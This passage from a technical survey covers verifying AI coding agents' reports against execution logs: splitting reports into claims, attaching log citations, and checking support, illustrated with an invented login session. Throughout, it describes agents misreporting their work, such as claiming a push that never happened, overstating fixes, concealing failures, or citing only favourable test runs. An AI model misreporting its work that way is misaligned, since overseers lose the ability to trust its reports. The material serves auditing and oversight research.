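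The second record also has limits. The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the record holds only that command's exit status. The system's operator could also rewrite both records. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

A team that runs its own harness mainly needs to prevent the agent from accessing the log. A second record matters more to an outside auditor, who has no other reason to trust the harness.

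### How far existing systems go

Published systems rarely claim this kind of protection. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found none whose description established that its traces were tamper-evident or attested, rather than merely logged. They caution that their selection is not exhaustive, and a system may have protections that its description omits. Dai and colleagues used a language model to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks. They found that three wrote their own append-only logs, but none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

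Standards for the contents of a log are more developed. PROV-DM, from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how people and programs produce things in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as test runs) and relations (such as use, generation and derivation). In these terms, E4 is an activity that used one version of `auth/session.py` and generated a test result. PROV-AGENT adapts PROV-DM to AI agents' prompts, decisions and tool calls. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, represents a run as a series of timed operations.

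PROV-DM has no relations for recording that a result supports or contradicts a claim, so Wang and colleagues add them. They argue that more detailed logging would not supply these relations, because a person or a model has to judge the claim against the evidence. For agents whose work will be audited, they recommend logging individual steps and using the rest of the budget to make runs replayable and to establish a consistent procedure for judging support.

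## Splitting a report into claims and setting the evidence each one needs

A log comes in numbered entries, but a report is running text, and one sentence can combine an action the agent took, an assumption and an opinion. Before comparing the report with the log, a checker has to divide the text into claims and decide what evidence would be enough for each. Errors at this stage are hard to fix later, because the checker won't examine a claim it failed to extract.

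### From sentences to claims

Suppose an agent writes, "The login code was a mess. I fixed and tested the session bug, and it works on mobile now too." The extractor, usually a language model following written instructions, selects the parts that evidence could confirm or refute, so it leaves out the remark about the mess. It adds the context needed to understand each sentence alone, replacing "it" with "login". It then splits the compound sentence into separate claims about the fix, the testing and whether login works on mobile.

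Researchers developed claim splitting to check generated text against encyclopedias and web pages. FActScore, a metric from 2023, divides biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) added steps to clarify vague references and remove claims irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods treat every claim as verifiable. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state with all the modifiers it needs, such as a time or place.

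When a claim keeps its modifiers, one wrong modifier makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) therefore stores the core of a claim separately from its qualifiers. In the invented login example, E4 supports the core of "all 44 authentication tests pass" but not the implied qualifier "on the code as delivered". On a set of biographies, scoring cores and qualifiers separately modestly reduced the average gap from human scores, from 0.092 to 0.082.

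*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a claim extractor that adds a test for ambiguity. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, even with its context, Claimify extracts nothing from it. It also puts inferred words in brackets, so a reviewer who reads "fixed the bug [in session handling]" could tell that the extractor added the bracketed words.

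### How often extraction goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source text | Checkable details that the claims cover | Claims where missing context changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
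| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

For the last column, the researchers wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched Google for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Some differences may come from the searches rather than the missing context. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged most of the results, although the researchers disagreed with it on only 5 of 80 claims when they checked the first column by hand.

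VeriScore rarely produced unsupported claims but missed nearly half of the checkable details. DnD covered the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. For an agent's report, missing claims are the more serious problem, because a missed overclaim reaches the reviewer unchecked, while a spurious claim can be dismissed on review.

Some manual checks found much lower error rates. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses and found that one misstated its source, 13 made no sense without their context, and 3 further claims were missing. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 text segments had problems, mostly minor, and none had omissions.

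Splitting text into claims produces more errors when the text is harder. In Liu and colleagues' tests of VeriScore, the stricter of two judge models rated 0.9% of the claims extracted from biographies as not following from the source, compared with 4.3% for answers about more abstract subjects. VeriScore sometimes added context that the source did not contain.

The closest measurement for coding agents concerns plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 planned steps that a model had extracted from agents' prose and found that 33 (19%) were not in the text. In some cases the model had turned a description of a fix into an intention to make it. Plans may be unusually difficult because the extractor has to separate what an agent intends from what it describes. But the two researchers did not report a similar check of the claims they extracted from reports, so the low error rates for biographies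 may not apply to agents' reports.

Extraction also varies from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A checker should therefore save the list it used, so that the agent and the reviewer are discussing the same claims. Extraction can also pick out text that isn't a claim. When two of the researchers labeled 300 extracted claims, they agreed that 24 were not claims.

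*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that an extractor can also correct a false claim while splitting it, so that the check judges the corrected claim instead of the one in the report. An extractor that had seen E2 might turn "all the tests passed the first time" into "41 tests passed the first time", which removes the false statement. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by having the extractor copy claims word for word. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes extraction without access to the source document, so that the model can only identify what a sentence asserts.

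The extractor should receive the agent's report and the user's request, but not the log. Adding missing context to a claim changes its wording, so the checker should store both the agent's exact words and the clarified claim.

### How the split changes the verdict

Suppose the agent in the login example had stopped after E3. It had run the tests, seen three failures and edited `auth/session.py`, but it had not run the tests again. Its report says that it "fixed and tested the session bug". The verdict depends on how the extractor splits those words:

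| Split | Resulting claims | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Fixed and tested the session bug" | A lenient judge finds an edit and a test run, and accepts the whole claim |
| At the word "and" | "Fixed the session bug"; "tested the session bug" | The second claim passes because of the test run in E2 |
| With the implied order restored | "Edited the code to fix the session bug"; "tested the edited code"; "the session bug no longer occurs" | Only the claim about the edit passes |
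| Too fine | "The project has session code"; "the agent edited it"; "the agent ran tests"; "the session bug no longer occurs" | Three of four claims pass |

The unsplit version can lead to a known error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to accept multipart claims when the evidence covered only some of the parts. Splitting at "and" avoids this error but loses the implication that the test came after the fix. The third version is the most useful because it includes that order in a claim.

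Splitting a bad report into smaller claims raises the percentage that pass, because it adds trivial claims that are easy to support. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, the claim that California banned plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. A reviewer should therefore pay more attention to which claims failed than to the percentage that passed.

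Splitting can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. A model that judged each claim whole had an F1 score of 86.2%, compared with 85.9%, 83.6% and 81.1% for three methods that split the claims first. With a smaller model, judging claims whole beat the best splitting method by about four points. The researchers' own splitting method scored lower mainly because it rejected true claims, since it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part.

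The effect grows with the number of parts. The summary sentences in *Averaging Bias* split into about five parts each on average. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of true parts, and its errors were independent, it would reject a true five-part sentence with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A checker can limit this damage by reporting a verdict for each part instead of rejecting the whole sentence. Each part can then have its own log citation.

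### The evidence each type of claim needs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from real coding agents' reports. Of these, 62.7% were about actions, 32.0% about outcomes and 5.3% about things the agent had not done. (The counts they give for the separate types add up to 20,472, and the percentages fit that smaller total.)

The large share of action claims does not mean that a single log entry could settle most of a report. "Replaced every call to `legacy_login`" is an action claim under this scheme, but it requires evidence about every call. Quantities and causes also need their own treatment, since Yang and colleagues found false claims of both kinds. A more detailed classification looks like this:

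| Type | Example | Evidence needed | Amount of log needed | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | C4: "pushed to the remote" | The call, its target and its result | Usually one entry | Yes, if the harness recorded the result |
| Outcome | C1: "fixed the session bug in `auth/session.py`" | A check of the result after the last relevant change | A set of entries | Only if the agent ran a suitable check |
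| Quantity | C2: "all 44 authentication tests pass" | The number itself, or the items to count | One entry or a set | Yes, if the output is complete |
| Universal | C3: "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" | A full list of cases and evidence for each | A set, plus a search for later changes | Only as far as the list is complete |
| Negative | C5: "did not touch the database configuration" | No matching event anywhere | The whole log | Only if the log captures every way it could happen |
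| Causal | "The crash came from the session cache" | Runs that differ only in the suspected cause | A set of entries | Only if the agent made that comparison |
| Judgement or forecast | "The code is cleaner"; "this should handle more users" | Facts behind the opinion or prediction | Entries for those facts | No, though it can contradict the facts |

C4 is the simplest. One successful push to the right destination would be enough, but the log has none.

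C2 belongs to two types. E4 supplies its number, but "pass" is in the present tense, so C2 is also an outcome claim about the delivered code, which the agent edited again after E4.

For C1, a checker needs E2, E3 and E4 together, because they show failures, an edit and then no failures. They support the claim only if at least one of the failing tests reproduced the session bug. The checker might be able to tell this from the test names, but not from the number 44. If the later edits could affect the session code, they raise the same problem as for C2.

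C3 needs evidence of either a replacement in all four files found in E6 or a later search that found no remaining calls. C5 has no entry to cite, and the checker must decide which files count as "the database configuration" before looking for changes to them.

A causal claim often requires an experiment that the agent never ran. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an audio program was silent, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The main agent reported that this component produced a stream with no audio. Sound returned after a later change bypassed that component and several others. The log could support the claim that the bypass worked, but not that this component had been at fault.

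### Why an outcome needs a verifying action

An action claim can cite the tool call that performed the action, but an outcome claim has to cite the action that verified the outcome. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose building this distinction into the interfaces where people review agents' work. An edit meant to fix a bug leaves the same log entry whether or not it works, so a claim that the bug is fixed has to cite a check that would have turned out differently if the fix had failed, such as a test that reproduces the bug.

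In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious security findings. The page still explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect there. The agent could have accurately cited its edit, but it needed to check the page's results to support the claim that refreshing would show all the findings.

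The verifying action must also cover the conditions in the claim. In a database task, two tests of the indexes (structures that speed up searches) passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But the tests did not establish that the code worked on tables whose key already combined several columns, and on those tables it stopped before restoring the indexes.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, set out these requirements as a list of conditions, φ₁ to φₙ, for each claim c. The conditions should together be enough to establish the claim:

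φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c

A language model then searches for two kinds of counterexample to the list. If every condition can hold while the claim is false, a condition is missing. If the claim can be true while a condition fails, the list is too strict. For C1, the conditions "the agent edited `auth/session.py`" and "the authentication tests passed afterwards" would be incomplete, because the tests might never trigger the session bug.

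An evidence requirement that is too strict produces false alarms. One agent reported that the command `npm install` had generated the file `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, but their human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file. An action can therefore serve as evidence of its own outcome when the tool's behavior is predictable enough, which is not the case when an agent edits code to fix a bug.

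Sun and colleagues' system goes further than a log-based checker can, because it inspects the finished files and runs new checks. If the log is the only evidence for the final outcome, the system marks that outcome "unverified".

They tested it on 36 tasks, each with five agent runs that included both successes and failures. The system ranked a successful run first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a scoring method that used the same model. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the lists of conditions contributed.

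### Vague and hedged claims

The claim "Improved the robustness of session handling" reports an accomplishment without naming a file, command or result that a checker could look for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's extractor marks a claim as verifiable only when it names a file, command or test result. Claimify discards a whole sentence if it cannot resolve an ambiguity in it, even when other parts are clear. This caution makes sense when the aim is to avoid wrong verdicts, but it also means that a checker can fault fewer claims in a vague report.

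An average score can hide how many answers contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues tested one model whose answers were mostly too short to contain any. Its average precision, the share of claims that the evidence supported, was 0.101 when they counted those answers as zero and 0.781 when they left them out. A checker should therefore report how many claims it extracted and show the sentences that yielded none.

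The user's request can make some vague claims checkable. If the user asked for an update to a particular pull request, "done" implies that the update reached that pull request. Sun and colleagues have a model derive the conditions for the final outcome from the task and basic information about the starting files, without showing it the agent's account. This prevents the agent from replacing the user's goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests that came with the task. If the claim is still too vague, the checker can ask the agent for a more specific one or mark the original "not checkable".

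Hedged claims need a different approach. Removing "should" from "the plugin should start normally" makes the agent's claim stronger than it was, while discarding the sentence as a forecast leaves its reassurance unchecked. In the plugin case, Yang and colleagues judged that "should" preserved some uncertainty, but that the agent's assurance that startup would not hang went beyond the evidence. A checker therefore has to read the hedge and the assurance together.

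They suggest reporting that the plugin passed its standalone test with a mock client and that its startup in the real program has not yet been checked. The first claim can cite the test. The second can be checked against the whole log, which should contain no later test of the real program.

When a claim is hedged, a checker should keep the hedge and look for the facts behind it. If the agent edited the code and wrote "the tests should pass now" without running them, the checker can label this an unverified forecast. If the agent ran the tests after its last edit and three failed, the checker should flag the sentence, because the agent had evidence against its forecast.

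Hedging can also hide real progress. One agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places, but at one of them it had only imported the code for it. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also leave out the tooltips the agent did add. Yang and colleagues propose testing evaluators with overstated, accurate and overly hedged reports of the same work. The score for the report should change without affecting the score for the work. By the same standard, if an agent writes that it "may have updated" `api.py` and E7 shows the edit, the checker should suggest the definite statement.

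## Attaching log citations to claims

Each claim now needs a link to the log entries that support it. The model that writes the report can cite entries as it writes each sentence, or a second pass can search the log after the report is written. A separate program can also follow the session and build a graph that connects log entries to claims.

These methods differ in who decides that an entry supports a claim. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent records classifies links by origin. The harness can record some links itself, such as the one between a test run and its output. A link that a person or model adds after reading the record is *inferred*, and a link that the agent asserts about its own work is *declared*. A link between a claim and its supporting entry is always inferred or declared, because no harness can observe support. The survey rates declared links as the weakest, and an agent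 that cites evidence for its own report produces links of this kind.

### Citing while writing

TRACER, the model from Yu and colleagues that answers questions about images, writes its citations along with its sentences. Its tools describe the image, read text in it, search the web and so on. Every tool call has an identifier, such as OCR_1 for a call to the text reader. Each sentence needs at least one record with three parts:

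(ℓ, z, r)

Here ℓ is the tool call, z is the cited passage or detail, and r is one of three relations between that evidence and the sentence. The examples below come from the invented login session, and the shares come from Yu and colleagues' dataset:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The sentence repeats what the output states | "44 tests passed", from E4 | 66.5% |
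| Compression | The sentence shortens the output without adding reasoning | "Several files call `legacy_login`", from E6 | 10.5% |
| Inference | The sentence combines outputs or calculates from them | "The failures stopped after the edit to `auth/session.py`", from E2, E3 and E4 | 23.0% |

The relation determines how a checker should compare the sentence with the evidence. A quotation should match the cited text almost word for word, while an inference adds a step of reasoning that the checker has to follow.

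A verifier gives each record three scores of 0 or 1 and multiplies them:

v = v(turn) × v(source) × v(relation)

The scores show whether the tool call exists, whether the cited text comes from its output, and whether that text supports the sentence in the stated way. Suppose the claim "pushed to the remote" cited E10 with the words "push successful". E10 exists but doesn't contain those words, so v(source) and therefore v are 0. If the record quoted the real output, "ahead of remote by 1 commit", v(source) would be 1, but v(relation) would be 0 because that text doesn't support the claim.

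In Yu and colleagues' tests, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned all three scores. A simple text search could assign the first two for text, because the instructions for creating the training data already require the cited text to be an exact substring of the tool's output.

During training, the model earned a traceability reward only if every record for every sentence passed:

R(trace) = C × the product of all the v scores

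C is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The total reward also depended on whether the answer was correct and on R(cite), the share of the model's tool calls that at least one valid record cited:

R(total) = R(answer) × R(trace) × (1 + 0.5 × R(cite))

A correct answer with nine valid records and one invalid record therefore earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on example answers with records. They then used these rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores. They tested the model on 2,550 questions, and also repeated the reinforcement learning with one of the two citation rewards removed each time. In the table, an answer is traceable if all its records pass the verifier. Precision and recall compare the model's records with reference records.

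| Training | Traceable answers | Record precision | Record recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 77.53% | 68.42% | 73.15% | 73.56% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 93.61% | 89.24% | 91.85% | 78.23% |
| The same, without R(trace) | 91.67% | 82.15% | 83.40% | 74.58% |
| The same, without R(cite) | 87.28% | 74.20% | 85.12% | 75.13% |

The all-or-nothing reward added only about two points of traceability. Removing R(cite) lowered traceability by more than six points, probably because R(cite) counts a tool call only when a *valid* record cites it, so it rewards valid citations too. The all-or-nothing reward made a larger difference to how closely the records matched the reference set.

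These results are for very short answers. The reference answers average 2.4 sentences and about 2.6 records, and a typical session has fewer than three tool calls. If records fail independently, a 93.61% chance that all 2.56 records pass implies that each one passes about 97.5% of the time. A report with 20 records would then be fully traceable with probability

0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60

An all-or-nothing reward would also give zero to many long reports with only one bad citation, leaving the model little to learn from. Another weakness of the high score is that training and testing used the same kinds of check.

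TRACER also depends on citations that a model added after the fact. To create the training examples, a model read finished sessions with the correct answers, wrote an explanation for each and attached the records. Only 14,183 of the 23,655 examples passed the filters. A model can therefore learn to cite as it writes by training on examples that another model annotated afterwards, which would be a practical way to get training data from existing agent logs.

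### How often model-written citations fail

Most evidence about model-written citations comes from systems that answer questions using web pages or scientific papers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of their quality:

citation accuracy = correct citations ÷ all citations given

citation thoroughness = correct citations ÷ all correct citations that were possible

If an answer gives seven citations, four of them correct, and the sources offer ten correct pairings of statement and source, accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. Other studies use *citation recall*, the share of statements needing a citation whose citations support them. (This is different from the recall of a check, which is the share of false or unsupported claims that it flags.)

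Early AI search engines often gave citations that didn't support their statements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters found that an average of 74.5% of citations supported their statements, ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% across four engines. Citation recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI.

More recent audits cover deep-research agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark that found citation accuracy ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found much lower figures. For the 11 frontier models, between 39% and 77% of citations passed a fact check against the cited page.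 For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% passed the fact check.

Accuracy also fell as the agents did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, citation accuracy dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of citations that led to relevant pages stayed above 92%. If the same happens with execution logs, citations will look plausible but be least reliable in long sessions, which are the hardest for a reviewer to check without them.

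The scoring method may account for some of these failures. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the agent may have meant it for only the last one. They also counted a citation as a failure if the judge was uncertain. Differences in scoring rules like these make it hard to compare percentages from different audits. Models released since then may also do better.

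Citations often support only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical questions, almost all the cited papers existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. (A second judge model put the last figure at 10.6%.) In the login session, citing the edits to `api.py` and `cli.py` would only partly support the claim "replaced every call to `legacy_login`".

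*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used execution logs to find where citation errors began in three open-source systems. In each system, a main agent writes the report from material that other agents collect. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, which often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

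In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts that an agent copied from a single document had problems, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 70% of the main agent's errors involved citations rather than invented content. Its material supported the statements, but it left out the citation, gave an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original document, which is like citing a subagent's claim that it finished a task instead of the log of its work.

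Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's main agent the original excerpts instead of the combined notes. The share of citations that supported their statements rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is uncertain because the standard errors were about four points. Their automatic method also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences, so all their error rates are approximate. Even so, the result supports giving a report's writer the log entries themselves, with their identifiers, and not just summaries.

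Citing a log is easier in some respects than citing the web, because the harness assigns the identifiers, no link can break, and the system can reject any identifier that isn't in the log. But logs are repetitive, and a model could easily cite E2 when it should cite E4. The web figures are a reason to watch for such errors, but not a good estimate of how often they would happen with logs.

### Adding citations after the prose exists

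A second pass searches the log for an entry to cite for each finished claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) describes a simple version called PostCite, which finds the passage that best matches a statement and cites it.

That rule would often cite the wrong entry if used on a log. The best match for "pushed to the remote" is probably E10, the only entry that mentions the remote, but E10 is evidence against the claim. A second pass over a log therefore has to be able to report that it found no support, and it should label entries that contradict the claim. It should also search only what the tools returned, not the agent's own messages.

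Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during and after writing on four datasets. *Coverage* is the share of reference citations that appear in the response, and *correctness* combines precision and recall. The table shows the most elaborate method of each type:

| Dataset | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
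|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific text) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset. On FEVER, the closest of the four datasets to checking separate claims, citing while writing was far more accurate but missed most of the reference citations. In a human evaluation, every claim had proper support in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and in 69% of responses with citations added during writing.

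These results are only a rough guide. Saxena and colleagues used different methods for the two types, so timing was not the only difference between them. They also define coverage in almost the same words as recall, which is part of correctness. But they report 27% coverage and 94% correctness, so the two scores must measure different things.

Whether to add citations during or after writing seems to depend on the model that writes the report. *AGRaME* (2024) found that citations added afterwards were better than those that models with 4 and 7 billion parameters wrote themselves. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), a rule-based second pass helped only models that cited poorly, and it lowered both precision and recall for models that already cited well. All three comparisons used small models, so they don't settle the question for current coding agents.

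A second pass has other advantages for agent reports. It can search the full log, even if the writer worked from a summary of its earlier conversation. If a different model runs it, an agent concealing a failure cannot choose the evidence. It can also run after the last revision, when the writer's own citations may have disappeared. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that OpenAI's deep-research agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7.0 supported claims when it revised its reports, and that 68% of the reports Perplexity's Sonar produced after reflecting on its own draft contained no citations.

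A system can combine the two methods by having the writer cite its evidence, then running a second pass that finds evidence for the same claims without seeing the writer's citations. If the writer cites E9, the commit, for "pushed to the remote" and the second pass returns E10, a reviewer knows to check that claim. Agreement is less informative, because both models could choose the same plausible but inadequate entry.

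### Building a graph from the log

LEDGER, by Kim and colleagues, starts from the log instead of the report. While the agent works, a separate model called the tracer reads the session and builds a graph in three layers:

- **Trace records** are the messages, tool calls and results from the session transcript.
- **Evidence nodes** group closely related records into one unit of work, such as a command and its output. Files, patches, tables and plots have their own nodes, called artifacts.
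- **Workflow nodes** group evidence nodes into phases of the task, such as inspecting, executing, validating and claiming.

Typed edges connect the nodes. In the login session, they might look like this:

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A request or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request frames the edits |
| `uses` | A step takes a file or other resource as input | E4 uses `auth/session.py` |
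| `produces` | A step creates or changes something | E5 produces a new version of `auth/token.py` |
| `informs` | A result shapes a later step | The search in E6 informs the edits in E7 and E8 |
| `checked_by` | A later step checks a change or result | The test run in E4 checks the edit in E3 |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim | E3 supports "edited `auth/session.py`" |

A reviewer can start from a claim, follow its `supports` edges to a file or test run, and open the original record. The reviewer can also use the graph to find actions that no claim mentions. For example, the report leaves out the edit to `auth/token.py`, but the graph includes it without a `checked_by` edge, so a reviewer could see that the agent never tested it.

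Only the trace records come from fixed rules. The tracer model groups them, assigns each node a type and draws the edges, so a `supports` edge is one model's interpretation of another model's work. Kim and colleagues warn that these decisions can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so they keep the original records visible and describe the graph as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies, both of Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analyzed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because a required software package wasn't installed, and the graph linked the failure to the repairs, the successful rerun and the agent's checks of the finished tables and plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar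 functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which behavior each run had covered.

These examples show that the graph can be used to answer useful questions, but not how often the answers are right. Kim and colleagues did not count missing or incorrect edges, compare the graph with a plain log, or describe a false claim found using the graph. They suggest tracing the same session repeatedly to see whether the result stays the same.

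They also suggest replacing the tracer's decisions with recorded facts where possible. A harness that stores a hash of every file after each call could supply most `uses` and `produces` edges, giving the tracer a reliable record of which step changed which file.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation can support a sentence without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. They call it *faithful* only if it meets three conditions:

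1. The document was among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" based on its training and then search for a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer did not come from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiments. They regard citations added in a second pass as unfaithful by design, because the search for evidence plays no part in producing the answer.

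This distinction matters very little for a claim about what happened during a session. If E4 records 44 passing tests, the sentence "the second test run passed 44 tests" is true whether the model read E4, remembered it or guessed. A log entry from a trustworthy harness directly records the event, whereas a document about Germany is somebody's account of the world and could be wrong, so a reader may care how the model used it.

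Testing for faithfulness could reject good log citations. Yu and colleagues filtered their training examples by removing each cited passage and running the example again, and they discarded the example if the answer and its records didn't change. But a log often contains the same fact twice, as when an edit appears in the original tool call and again in a later list of changes. Both are sound evidence of the edit, yet removing either one would not change the answer or its records.

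Faithfulness matters more when an agent explains its reasons. "I edited `auth/token.py` because the session tests pointed to expired tokens" is a claim about why the agent made the edit. The log can show whether the tests mentioned expired tokens, but not whether that led to the edit. Wang and colleagues label links based on an agent's stated reasoning "declared", and a checker should present such reasons as the agent's own account.

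A model that decides on its conclusion first may cite only the evidence that supports it. For example, it might cite a passing test run and omit a later run that failed, so the report would mislead even if every citation were correct. Measuring which log entries influenced the model would not solve this, because the passing run may really have influenced it. The checker has to search the log for the failing run, whichever entries the model relied on.

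Unfaithful citations limit what a reviewer can infer about the rest of the report. If an agent guessed a test result correctly, that gives the reviewer no reason to trust its next guess. A high share of supported claims is therefore weak evidence that the claims nobody could check are true.

### How much of an entry to cite

A correct citation to 2,000 lines of build output can still be useless, because the reader has to search all of them to confirm the claim. A citation that long can also cause trouble for an automatic judge. Onweller and colleagues cut each web page to 5,000 characters before a model judged its relevance. A log checker that did the same with test output could lose the summary of passes and failures, which usually comes at the end.

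Citing a single log line can leave out information needed to understand it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters to cite chunks in their answers. To separate the effect of chunk size from that of the amount of evidence, they compared only statements that cited similar total numbers of sentences. They scored the citations with F1, which combines the share of cited chunks that were relevant with how fully the chunks together supported the statement.

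Cited passages of one or two sentences scored worst. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of evidence, the best length was 4 or 8 sentences, and in the other four it was 16 or 32. Using the best length instead of single sentences raised the score by a median of 40% but barely changed the correctness of the answers. In one example, the model cited the sentence that named a person but not the following sentences, which explained his relationship to someone else.

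Part of this gain may come from the scoring. A chunk of eight sentences is more likely than a single sentence to contain something relevant, so counting relevant chunks favors larger ones. The models also wrote their answers and citations at the same time, with the complete document in context, whereas an agent at the end of a long session may not have its complete log in context.

Unlike prose, logs have a natural unit, the entry, which keeps a line such as "44 passed" together with the command that produced it. The model can therefore cite a short passage by entry and line number, such as "E4, line 1,998", and the interface can display that passage with the command and a few neighboring lines. A program can confirm that the passage exists, and the reader gets enough context to interpret it.

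Some claims need more than a short passage of the log as evidence. "The build produced no warnings" depends on every line of the output, so it should cite the whole entry, along with the result of a repeatable text search for warnings.

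## Checking whether a cited entry supports its claim

Once the claims have citations, a checker can compare each claim with the entry it cites. A simple program can do part of this by comparing names, numbers and exact words, which takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time. Deciding whether the entry supports the claim usually takes a language model, and these models make mistakes, often by accepting claims that the evidence doesn't support.

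Suppose the agent in the invented login example attached these citations to its report:

| Claim | Wording | Cited entries |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | "fixed the session bug in `auth/session.py`" | E2, E3, E4 |
| C2 | "all 44 authentication tests pass" | E3, E4 |
| C3 | "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" | E6, E7, E8 |
| C4 | "pushed to the remote" | E10 |
| C5 | "did not touch the database configuration" | none |

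C3 is false because the agent edited only two of the four files that call `legacy_login`. C4 is false because the agent never pushed.

### Rules that a program can apply

The table lists four rules, roughly from weakest to strongest, with a bad citation that each one catches and another that it misses:

| Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The cited entry exists | "pushed to the remote", citing E14 | The same claim citing E9, which records only a commit |
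| The quoted text occurs in the entry | "0 failed", quoted from E2 | "41 passed", quoted from E2 without the words "3 failed" |
| The reported value equals the recorded one | "46 tests passed", citing E4 | "edited 3 files", citing the 3 failures in E2 |
| The exit status agrees with the claim | "the tests passed", citing E2 | "pushed to the remote", citing E10, because `git status` succeeds whether or not anyone has pushed |

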